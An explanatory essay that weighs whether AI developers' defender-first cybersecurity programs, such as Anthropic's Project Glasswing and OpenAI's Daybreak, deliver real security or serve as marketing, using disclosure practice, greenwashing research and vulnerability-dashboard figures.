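# Are AI Developers' Cyber-Defense Programs Substance or Marketing? How to Judge the Evidence

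## What defender-first programs are and what critics charge

In a defender-first program, an AI developer gives chosen defenders a capable model, or the model's findings, before or instead of general release. The defenders may be government agencies, maintainers (the people responsible for a software project), or security teams at banks, utilities and software companies. Such programs exist because AI models have become good at finding software flaws, and the same model can help defenders fix a flaw or attackers exploit it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all run such programs and publicize what their models find.

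Critics suspect the developers of security-washing, which means overstating how effective a security program is to gain reputation, regulatory goodwill or cover for a release. Readers need to know how people fix a flaw to judge that suspicion, because a developer can announce a success before most of the work is done.

### From flaw to fix

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to do something the software should not allow. Suppose a small open-source library opens picture files for other programs. Each file begins with a number giving the picture's size. The library sets aside that much memory, then copies in the whole picture without checking that it fits. An attacker can make a file that lists the picture's size as 100 bytes when it is actually 10,000. The extra bytes overwrite neighboring memory, and the program crashes or, if the attacker has arranged those bytes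 carefully enough, runs the attacker's instructions.

Now a model reads the library's code and flags the missing check. So far this is only a candidate finding, meaning an unconfirmed vulnerability. Another part of the code may already reject such files. Someone has to triage the finding by building the bad file, feeding it to the library, seeing what happens, and rating how serious the result is. A crash in a desktop photo album matters much less than control of a server that processes pictures uploaded by strangers. Turning the flaw into a working attack, called an exploit, is a further and usually harder step.

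If the flaw is real, the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes the details only after a set period or a fix, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the usual timetable as 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. To prove an early discovery without revealing the details, a finder can publish a commitment hash, a short code computed from the report. Others can later use the hash to check that the report hasn't changed.

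The maintainer, often a volunteer, then writes the patch. For the picture library, a few lines might be enough, though the maintainer still has to check that ordinary pictures open as before. Once the fix is in the library's own code, the flaw counts as patched upstream. By then it often also has a public identifier, such as a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record or a GHSA (GitHub Security Advisory). Users of a photo app that contains the library remain vulnerable until the app adopts the new version and they install the update. Meanwhile, attackers can read the public fix and work out what it repaired.

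After a model finds a flaw, much work remains before users are safer. Anthropic conceded this in May, writing that progress once depended on how fast people could find vulnerabilities and now depended on how fast they could verify, disclose and patch them.

### The programs

The best-known program began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the decision not to make it generally available. Eleven outside organizations joined as launch partners, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could run the model on their own code and on open-source code, at first with free usage credits. Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself and sent findings to the maintainers, who had to deal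 with them whether or not they used the model. The early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing on June 2, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many came from power, water, health care and communications, which the first group had barely covered. A week later Anthropic released a related model with safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to the general public and offered Glasswing members an upgrade to the less restricted Mythos 5, as Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On June 12 the White House directed that no foreign national use either model, and Anthropic responded by pausing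 both for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The government's order abruptly disrupted defenders who had built their work around Mythos 5.

By late summer Anthropic was widening access again, with a different method. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), dated August 21, Anthropic reasoned that the danger lies mostly in letting a user steer the model directly. Someone who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert can do much less harm with it. The company therefore put Mythos 5 behind its code-scanning product, Claude Security, and began working with security vendors to build it into theirs. Then on October 6 it reorganized direct access into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

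- Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and triage, and individuals can apply for it, including open-source maintainers and independent researchers.
- Red Team Access is for organizations that attack systems with the owner's permission in order to test them.
- Specialized Access is for authorized attacks on things like power grids and interbank transfer systems, and Anthropic reviews each applicant in collaboration with the US government.

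Existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access. In six months, Glasswing went from a group of invited companies to the top level of a program with an application form.

OpenAI had started earlier and more quietly. On February 5, it announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that security workers who verified their identity could bypass some of the safeguards that block cybersecurity requests. More permissive models were available by invitation only. On April 14, one week after the Glasswing announcement, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) expanded the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model that refuses fewer requests and can analyze a compiled program without its source code.

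OpenAI launched Daybreak in May. According to DIGIT's *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak*, Trusted Access mainly helps vetted users find and fix vulnerabilities, while Daybreak is meant to address risk earlier, as developers build the software. The Daybreak name now covers nearly all of OpenAI's defensive work, including Patch the Planet. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page describes Patch the Planet as a joint effort with the security firm Trail of Bits to have experts validate findings and test patches before maintainers have to look at them.

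In August OpenAI split access to Daybreak into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced work with a special model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own test of how often models carry out advanced cybersecurity requests, the ordinary public model completed 1.5% of them, Daybreak Blue 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95%. Blue therefore hardly differs from the public model on the tasks that make these models sensitive, though it does support code scanning, patch checking and malware analysis. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (OpenAI, September 3, 2026) counts 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces but does not say how many have each tier. It also promises subsidized access for water utilities, community banks, local governments and others with small security budgets.

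Google's efforts are the oldest, and they began with findings instead of access. Two Google teams, DeepMind and Project Zero, built Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown vulnerabilities. By November 2024 it had found its first one in real software, according to Google's *A summer of security*. The flaw was a buffer overflow in the database engine SQLite, the same general kind of mistake as in the invented picture library. Google later announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw in time to stop attackers from exploiting it, but declined to explain how, as SecurityWeek noted in *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*. Outsiders could confirm that the flaw existed, but they had only Google's word that an attack had been under way.

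CodeMender works at the other end of the process, writing patches. Popa and Flynn (2025) reported in *Introducing CodeMender* that open-source projects had accepted 72 of its security fixes over six months, and that human researchers reviewed every patch before sending it. One of the projects was libwebp, an image library in which attackers had once used a buffer overflow to break into iPhones. CodeMender annotated parts of libwebp's code so that the compiler inserts the missing size checks, which would make most such overflows there unexploitable.

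Google did not restrict access to a model until July 2026. That month it opened CodeMender to Google Cloud customers with ordinary models and reserved the version with a specialized model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, for governments and trusted partners (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026, *Now in preview*). In September the restricted offer grew into the Fairwind Program, with a newer model. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, counts more than 650 participants.

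### The charge

The accusation that all this is marketing has three parts, and different people hold them. They concern reputation, regulation and release.

Security researcher and author Bruce Schneier made the charge about reputation most bluntly. Six days after Glasswing launched, he called it "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* and added that it had worked, since reporters were repeating the company's talking points. In the same post, he granted that the new models write effective exploits without human help and can chain several flaws together, and he told panicking readers that they were right about the problem. But he argued that the model was less special than the publicity suggested, noting that the security company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's finds with older, cheaper models that anyone could use.

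By June he had become more critical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote that Mythos was simply not better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, that almost none of the reported flaws had a patch, and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. These complaints need different evidence. Anyone can count patches, but comparing Mythos with its rivals requires a side-by-side test. Aisle's result does not settle that comparison, because a flaw is easier to find once somebody has announced it. The disclosure timetable explains only some of the missing details, since a developer can publish error rates and methods without exposing unpatched flaws.

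Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, had asked for that kind of information in April. In Mashable's *Is Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing a PR stunt?* (2026), Khlaaf said Anthropic had left out the rate of false alarms, a comparison with existing security tools, and the amount of human review behind the headline number. Khlaaf suggested that the vagueness might help attract investment, and that Anthropic could present withholding the model as a public service when doing so also kept experts from testing its claims. Anthropic did not answer Mashable's questions, though in May it published a confirmation rate for part of its findings. Tal Kollender, who runs the security firm Remedio, called the launch "brilliant corporate theater" and said the industry already had too many tools that detect flaws. The second criticism is more damaging, because a better tool for finding flaws may help defenders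 very little if they lack the staff to fix the ones they already know about.

The criticism about regulation is less settled. Critics fear regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the companies they ought to govern, and most of them are warning about what a program might become. Suspicion of the companies' motives predates Glasswing. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering", and 404 Media, in *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, observed that many of the industry's critics would agree that the companies' warnings are self-serving, because they make the companies seem more valuable and powerful.

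In an article on antitrust law in the journal ProMarket, Madhavi Singh objected that Glasswing lets a private group of very large companies share information and early access without government oversight, while excluding their smaller competitors. Google, for example, can use Mythos to secure its browser, an advantage that a rival browser maker lacks. Singh also reported some critics' view that the security argument is a pretext for not sharing models more widely, but the article proposes only a modest remedy, which is to ask the US Department of Justice to review the arrangement in advance.

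A more hopeful essay, by a researcher who helped design Meta's Oversight Board, also shows why the worry is reasonable. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* argues that Glasswing could grow into real self-regulation for the whole industry, with the advantage of not having to wait for Congress. As of April, though, one company led Glasswing, which had no power to block the launch of any model. The essay warns that such a body might turn into a cartel, and a critic would add that lawmakers might accept it in place of binding rules.

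Critics also charge that a developer declares a model too dangerous to sell, attracts attention, and then sells it anyway, citing the defensive program as proof of good conduct. The telecoms analyst Richard Windsor predicted this sequence within days of the launch. Quoted in Fierce Network's *Is Anthropic's Mythos a cybersecurity breakthrough, or just 'criti-hype'?*, he guessed that Mythos was an unfinished product on a soft launch with trusted customers, and that Anthropic would find it safe shortly before it next needed to raise money. When Fable 5 went on general sale two months later, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the claims made for language models, felt vindicated. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he summed up the routine as "Scare, hype, release" and traced it to 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous and later released it. Several people involved in that decision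 went on to found Anthropic.

The pattern is real, but it is also consistent with an innocent explanation. Anthropic had written in the April announcement that it eventually wanted to release models of this class, once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous uses, so selling Fable 5 was not a reversal. The timing is awkward for Anthropic, though. On June 2 it wrote that it had not yet developed strong enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no one else had either. The general release came on June 9. The released model did send high-risk security requests to an older model. That solution is cruder than the one Anthropic had said it was looking for, but it may be sufficient.

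### What the developers say for themselves

All three companies give roughly the same reason for serving defenders first. They say attackers will soon have similar models whatever any single developer does, so defenders should get a head start, meaning a period when they have a capability and attackers have no equivalent. Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. OpenAI says a "defender's window" is closing. Google DeepMind (2026) justified limiting its cyber model by saying this would give frontline defenders a head start.

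Anthropic and OpenAI differ on who should choose the defenders. Anthropic began by picking organizations whose failure would hurt the most people; for most of the organizations that joined in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. OpenAI in effect rejected this approach in April, when it promised clear criteria and identity checks on the ground that it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI also argues that "Find vulnerabilities in my code" reads the same whether it comes from the code's owner or a thief. A filter strict enough to stop the thief will therefore get in the owner's way, and checking who is asking is one way to avoid this.

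This reasoning is sound but incomplete. A head start helps only to the extent that defenders write and install fixes before it ends, and critics can measure how much of that they do.

Some outside observers sided with Anthropic. Forrester, in *Project Glasswing*, treated the announcement as valid and concerning, and judged that Anthropic and its partners had backed up their assertions with evidence. It cited the FFmpeg flaw that automated tools had missed and the fact that a dozen companies, many of them competitors, were working together. The FFmpeg flaw is good evidence that the model can find things other tools overlook, though one flaw cannot show how often it does so. The partners' participation is weaker evidence, because a company offered free early access to a powerful model, along with favorable publicity, has reason to accept even if it doubts the larger claims. Forrester also expected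 regulators to adopt Glasswing as their reference case for highly capable AI. It meant this as a forecast for security managers, but critics of self-regulation worry about exactly this kind of influence.

Several people Mashable interviewed saw elements of both stewardship and marketing in Anthropic's approach. Div Garg, a Stanford AI researcher who also runs a company, said Anthropic could have skipped the public announcement, but he thought limiting access to those who maintain critical software was what one would want a business to do. Howie Xu, an executive at the security company Gen, said of the two descriptions, "it's both, and that's not a criticism". Axios similarly concluded that selective access keeps dangerous capabilities with vetted users and also lets developers earn money from them.

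A program can benefit the company that runs it and still improve security. Anthropic may have wanted publicity, and the maintainer of an image library may still have fixed a dangerous flaw because of an accurate report. A sincere company can also send maintainers more reports than they have time to read. The checks concern effects more than motives because outsiders can seldom establish what a company wanted, but they can often find out what happened to the flaws, to the people who received the reports, and to the rules and releases that followed.

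## Stating the charge so that evidence can count for or against it

People can maintain that a program is mere marketing whatever its results, if nobody says beforehand what would refute the charge. Suppose maintainers fix a thousand flaws that a developer's model found. A determined critic can still say the developer only wanted headlines. If they fix only ten, a determined supporter can say the program is young. Neither learns anything from the number of fixes unless both have first said what number they would expect if they were wrong.

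### The gap between claim and conduct

Security-washing involves claiming, or leading people to believe, that a developer's program protects them more than it does. Publicity for real work does not qualify, however loud it is. Two developers might each find the missing size check in the invented picture library. One reports it, helps the maintainer write the patch and then issues a triumphant press release. The other issues the same press release while its report sits unread in the maintainer's inbox. Both may want the same thing, perhaps a higher valuation, but only the second has misled anyone about how safe they are.

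A company can mislead without saying anything false, for example by reporting a real cut in emissions at one plant and omitting the increases everywhere else. Research on greenwashing, the environmental version of the problem, concentrates on this kind of selective disclosure. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) models a firm that discloses the good parts of its environmental record and omits the bad ones. *When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012) describes firms that mostly report their relatively benign harms, and so look transparent while hiding their true performance. According to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash*, about 60% of the companies that took part in the US Department of Energy's voluntary registry of greenhouse gas reductions had rising emissions, while companies that stayed out tended to cut theirs.

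In security, the flattering figures are the number of candidate findings, the number of partners and the amount of code scanned. The more important figures are the share of findings that are false alarms, the share of serious flaws that maintainers have patched, and the number of users who have installed the patches. A developer that publishes only the flattering figures may still be reporting them accurately.

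Lyon and Maxwell found that pressure from activists deters greenwashing but also leads some firms to disclose less. Anthropic publishes more data than OpenAI or Google, so critics have more to attack. A critic who attacks Anthropic's error rates but ignores the figures its rivals never published rewards those rivals for disclosing less. But an embarrassing admission doesn't clear a company. *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (2024) cites earlier research in which firms disclosed bad news as well as good, and in which greenwashing backfired when people thought it untruthful. Anthropic's concession in May that patching had become the bottleneck counts only modestly in its favor, because a company that fears a backlash has reason to admit what outsiders would soon discover.

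### When capability passes for protection

AI research has a closer parallel to security-washing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether the benchmarks that developers cite as evidence of safety measure anything other than how capable a model is. They statistically combined each of 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score. Then they checked how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

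Safety scores often tracked general capability very closely. For a test of moral knowledge called ETHICS, the correlation was 82%, about the same as the correlation between the math sections of the two main US college entrance exams. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, correlated negatively with capability, at −28% to −43%. Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked general capability. A developer could raise its scores on those just by training a bigger model, and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues did not measure how often developers do this, but they gave an example in which Google DeepMind reported as a safety result the part of a bias test that the test's creators had included only for comparison.

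The number of flaws a model finds is a capability measure of this kind. It would go up with the next model even if no maintainer fixed anything, and attackers could use the same ability. One benchmark that Ren and colleagues examined tests for hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and counts knowing less as safer. Its correlation with capability was −86%. A developer can therefore present the same improvement as protection or as danger, depending on the audience.

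The comparison is limited, because a higher score on ETHICS protects nobody by itself, whereas a flaw that a model finds can lead to better protection once somebody patches it. A large count of findings is therefore not a sign of washing, even though it doesn't yet measure security.

### What each part of the charge predicts

The charges about reputation, regulation and release lead to different predictions, and testing any of them requires an estimate of what would have happened without the program.

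| Part of the charge | What a substantive program would show | What a hollow program would show | The counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Maintainers confirm most reports and fix the serious flaws, and users receive the fixes | Reports pile up unconfirmed or unpatched while announcements count them as successes | Flaws that other tools and researchers would have found, and maintainers would have fixed, in the same period |
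| Regulation | The developer accepts binding rules and gives lawmakers evidence they can check | The developer or its allies cite the program as a reason to drop or weaken a rule | Rules that lawmakers would otherwise have passed |
| Release | The developer sets conditions for release in advance and delays when it has not met them | The release goes ahead on schedule whatever defenders have managed to fix | When, and with what safeguards, the developer or a rival would have released a similar model |

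The last column is the hardest to fill in, and both sides tend to skip it. If a model finds a flaw a year before a human researcher would have, the program has made that software safer for a year. This helps a lot if attackers would have found the flaw during that year, and very little otherwise. Any work the program displaces should be subtracted from this benefit. For example, a volunteer who spends a weekend on a report from Anthropic does not spend it on a worse flaw that somebody else reported.

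One charge can also be true while another is false. A program could fix thousands of serious flaws and still help to defeat a sensible law, or fix almost nothing and have no effect on any release. Showing that the vulnerability counts are sound therefore answers the charge about reputation but not the other two.

### Evidence that discriminates

An observation favors one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. The ratio of the two likelihoods determines how far a reader should change their mind.

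In an example with invented numbers, a reader initially thinks a program is equally likely to be substantive or washing. The developer then publishes an impressive list of partners. If 95% of substantive programs would have such a list, and 90% of washing programs would too, the probability that this program is substantive rises from 50% to about 51% (0.95 divided by the sum of 0.95 and 0.90).

Now suppose the developer publishes counts of fixed flaws that an independent auditor has checked. Many sound programs would never publish such counts, so their probability under substance is only 0.5. But a hollow program would have few fixes to count, so their probability under washing is 0.1. Dividing 0.5 by the sum of the two, 0.6, gives a probability of substance of about 83%. Audited counts are much less common than partner lists even among good programs, but they are far better evidence because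 the strength of evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities.

The same numbers apply to missing evidence. If the developer publishes no audited counts, the likelihoods are 0.5 for a substantive program and 0.9 for marketing, and the probability of substance falls to about 36%. The missing counts are a reason for doubt, but a weaker one than published counts would have been for confidence. The result also depends on the starting probability. A skeptic who starts at 20% ends up at 56% after seeing the audited counts, but at only 21% after seeing the partner list.

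Weak pieces of evidence add up when they are independent, but they rarely are. Ten independent pieces, each as weak as the partner list, would together take the even-handed reader to about 63%. But the partner list, the partners' quotations in the press release and the news stories that repeat them all follow from the same decisions to join. Forrester's point that competing companies had signed up for Glasswing rests on those decisions too, so a reader can count all of these as only one piece of evidence.

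Critics' favorite evidence often fails in the same way. Glasswing brought Anthropic a great deal of attention, but so would a program that worked.

Real programs fall along a range from "substantive" to "washing," and nobody knows the true likelihoods. The exercise is still useful because it makes people say which observations would surprise them.

### Promises that cost a hollow program more

Audited counts distinguish substantive programs from hollow ones because a developer with little to show stands to lose more than the auditor's fee. Economists call this kind of act a costly signal. Expense alone is not enough, because a developer that cannot deliver must lose more by sending the signal than one that can. Free usage credits can look generous, but they fail this test because unused credits cost the developer almost nothing, so a hollow program can offer them more cheaply than a good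 one.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a good reputation is worth 10 to a developer, that an audit costs 2, and that exposure brings a further loss of 15 on top of the lost reputation. A developer with a sound program gains 8 by promising an audit. If the auditor has an 80% chance of exposing a hollow program, a developer with one can expect to lose 12, so it doesn't promise an audit. If the auditor catches only one hollow program in ten, the same developer can expect to gain 5.5, so it promises an audit too, and readers learn nothing from the promise. With these numbers, the auditor needs to catch about a third of hollow programs for the promise to be informative.

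The value of a promise depends on who checks it and how well. For example, a commitment hash lets anyone check that a report existed by a certain date, but not that the flaw it describes was real.

### The chemical industry's experience

The chemical industry offers the best evidence on how voluntary programs work when promises are easy to make. Favorable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s, the decade when an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a program that required members to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to keep reducing waste, without specifying how much. Members assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to verify it.

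*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether membership made a difference. This was possible because American factories had been reporting their toxic emissions to the government since 1987, whether or not they belonged to the program. King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, through 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

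The firms that joined were dirtier than their peers at the start, and afterward they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation in firms' yearly improvement. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, a method that relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the program had not sped up members' improvement than that it had slowed it, a conclusion they drew cautiously.

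Over the same ten years the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. The trade association could have truthfully advertised that figure. But the rate of improvement rose after 1990 mainly among firms outside the program, which nobody could have seen without a comparison group.

King and Lenox attributed the result to opportunism. A voluntary standard can act as a "smoke screen" that keeps outsiders from telling good firms from bad ones. The two suggested that such programs may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people with no stake in the industry who know enough to judge it.

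The study's main weakness is that firms chose whether to join, and those that expected trouble cutting pollution may have been especially keen to do so. A later paper, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), corrected for this in part by using conditions at a firm's other plants. For example, local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey may push the whole company to join without directly changing what its plant in Louisiana emits. The paper found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program, at a time when the average plant was cutting pollution by 4% a year. The size of the effect is uncertain, because an earlier working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, which measured pollution relative to plant size, found no change on average and an increase of 7 to 9% in some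 versions of the analysis. Neither paper found that the program reduced pollution on average.

The same two researchers reached nearly the opposite verdict on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A different statistical method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents. Whether Responsible Care was "real" therefore depended on whether the question was about accidents or emissions.

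The industry responded to its critics by changing the program. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), its representative pointed to a modernized management system and third-party verification of a new security program. From 2005, all members had to be certified by a third party. This seems to be the remedy King and Lenox had called for, but *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible change in emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant change in accidents either. One possible explanation is that a certifier can confirm that a company follows its procedures without checking whether they accomplish anything.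 An audit of a security program could fail in the same way if it checked only that reports were sent, and not whether the reported problems were fixed.

Meanwhile, members benefited from belonging. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after the program began, an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others. *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?* (2018) reports that members received fewer planned government safety inspections, and possibly more lenient ones, though the overall chance of an inspection did not fall. So a voluntary program can bring its members reputational and regulatory benefits while failing at one of its main stated goals, which is close to what critics suspect of the AI developers.

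Responsible Care is a poor basis for predicting how Glasswing will turn out, however. Chemical firms shared one reputation, so each could leave the expensive work to the others, whereas Anthropic runs Glasswing itself and will take most of the blame if it fails. The chemical firms were also supposed to clean up their own plants, while a defender-first program mostly produces work for other people, and the developer can take credit before they have done it. The method carries over best. Somebody could compare the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned with similar projects that it did not, before and after April 2026. But software has no equivalent of the emissions reports, which covered members and non-members alike.

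### Heading off a law with real work

In economic theory, a program that shields an industry from regulation can still have substance, although Responsible Care might suggest otherwise. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models firms that cut pollution voluntarily to preempt a law. The firms first commit to binding cuts. Consumers see the cuts and decide whether to pay to organize and lobby for stricter rules. Because lobbying is expensive, firms can prevent it with cuts that are worth less to the public than the law would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would be worth 10 to the public and the campaign for it would cost 4. The public would gain only 6 from campaigning, so voluntary cuts worth somewhat more than 6 can prevent a campaign.

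Under certain conditions, voluntary cuts still leave both firms and consumers better off than a fight over a law would, partly because neither side has to pay for the fight. Maxwell and colleagues also offered some evidence that the threat of regulation leads firms to make real cuts. Emissions of 17 toxic chemicals that no law then limited fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Emissions per dollar of goods shipped were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which suggests that firms there had more reason to fear a law. Those states may also differ in other ways, and the analysis controlled for only some of them.

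In the model, voluntary work heads off the law because the work is real, so a developer cannot answer the charge about regulation by pointing to the flaws its program has fixed. Nor can a critic show that Glasswing lacked substance by showing that lawmakers backed off after it.

The reassuring part of the theory applies less well here, because it assumes that firms cannot take back what they have done and that the public can see it. A firm cannot take back a patch once it is installed, but it can change its terms of access, as Anthropic did within six months. The public can see very little of what happens to a private vulnerability report.

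Voluntary programs may also need the threat of law to keep companies honest. King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's program, which one scholar credited with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The nuclear program had the backing of a government regulator that could shut down a plant. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists outside pressure and impartial evaluation among the common features of successful programs. A security program that persuaded lawmakers not to regulate might therefore remove the pressure that had made it work.

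The charge of preempting regulation assumes that there was a law to preempt. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) argues that governments may turn to weak voluntary agreements because political opposition has already made stronger measures impossible, in which case the voluntary program doesn't replace a stronger rule. A critic who makes this charge against an AI developer therefore has to name a rule that had a real chance of passing, and a developer who denies it has to explain what happened to that rule.

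## Reading the vulnerability counts

In February 2026, some weeks before Project Glasswing began, Anthropic announced that its models had found more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software. It described three of them, and outsiders had no information they could use to check the rest. In *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, Malcolm (2026) tried to trace those three for a security mailing list, and none appeared to have a CVE.

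Since May 22, Anthropic has published a dashboard that sorts its open-source findings into stages, from a model flagging a possible vulnerability to a maintainer fixing it. Most of the competing headlines about Glasswing come from citing the count at one stage alone, or from dividing it by the count at another stage that has little to do with it.

### From candidates to patches

Anthropic (2026) updated the dashboard on November 2. The table shows the updated counts alongside those Anthropic (2026) reported at the dashboard's launch.

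| Stage | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 (8.3% of candidates) | 6,376 (16.8% of candidates) |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8% of reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2% of reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 (90.9% of reports) | 3,635 (71.5% of reports) |
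| Patched upstream | 97 (6.1% of reports) | 629 (12.4% of reports) |
| Identifiers | 88 | 733 (on a different definition) |

The top row counts unconfirmed candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced, before any triage. The count grows with the amount of code the models scan, and scanning is much faster than checking the results. In early October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the total at over 29,000 candidates, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By November 2, there were almost 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews.

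Six outside security firms triage the candidates and write up the confirmed ones for maintainers. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports that maintainers had received by November directly, without going through these firms. According to the dashboard, those 3,225 may include false positives, so the 5,087 reports are not a subset of the 6,009 confirmed findings, although the dashboard's layout makes it easy to think they are.

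Only 1,862 of the confirmed findings are listed as reported after review, which leaves 4,147. Some of those will be flaws the maintainer already knew about, but Anthropic concedes that it also has many confirmed bugs it has not had the capacity to report. This backlog may be larger than the number of confirmed findings already reported.

The direct reports also included many duplicates. In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The November dashboard shows 3,225. Anthropic explained that many of the reported findings duplicated its other findings, and that it had stopped counting those and some it had withdrawn. These removals seem to account for about a third of the unreviewed reports. Anthropic deserves some credit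 for publishing the correction, but maintainers had already received the duplicates.

An acknowledgment is any response from the maintainer, even a rejection. The share of reports acknowledged fell from 91% in May to 71% in November, and Anthropic's glossary links the figure to the growing volume of security reports that maintainers receive from all sources. A change in the mix of reports may also have contributed. In May the dashboard described all direct reports as sent at the maintainers' request, but by November it described requests as only one reason for sending them.

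"Patched upstream" means that a vulnerability was fixed after Anthropic reported it. The report may not have caused the fix, and Anthropic notes that users may not have installed it. Even so, the patched count of 629 is the best single number on the dashboard, because someone outside Anthropic had to change code for each fix. Anthropic also calls the patch count a more reliable measure of impact than the count of confirmed findings.

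The last row is the easiest to misread because its two figures count different things, so the rise from 88 to 733 doesn't show an eightfold increase. In May, Anthropic counted 88 patched findings that had an identifier. In November, it counted every identifier attached to any finding on its disclosure ledger, patched or not, for a total of 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories. Identifiers don't correspond one to one with findings. A finding can have both a CVE and an advisory. One advisory for FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, covers three findings, while one finding in the FreeBSD operating system has two CVEs.

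### Choosing the denominator

Multiplying the dashboard's "37,966 findings" by its "94.2% true positives" doesn't show that Claude has found almost 36,000 real vulnerabilities, because the 94.2% covers only the one candidate in six that the firms have reviewed. Anthropic prioritizes the candidates that seem most serious, so the reviewed ones may be much more likely to be real than the rest. The share of all candidates that are real could be anywhere from 16%, if every unreviewed one is false, to 99%, if every unreviewed one is true. The published figures don't narrow that range.

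Even for the candidates the firms did review, the 94.2% true-positive rate is generous. It includes bugs that somebody else had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because, for example, attackers can't normally reach the code. The rate is a fair measure of whether the model finds real bugs, but a poor guide to how many useful reports a maintainer will get.

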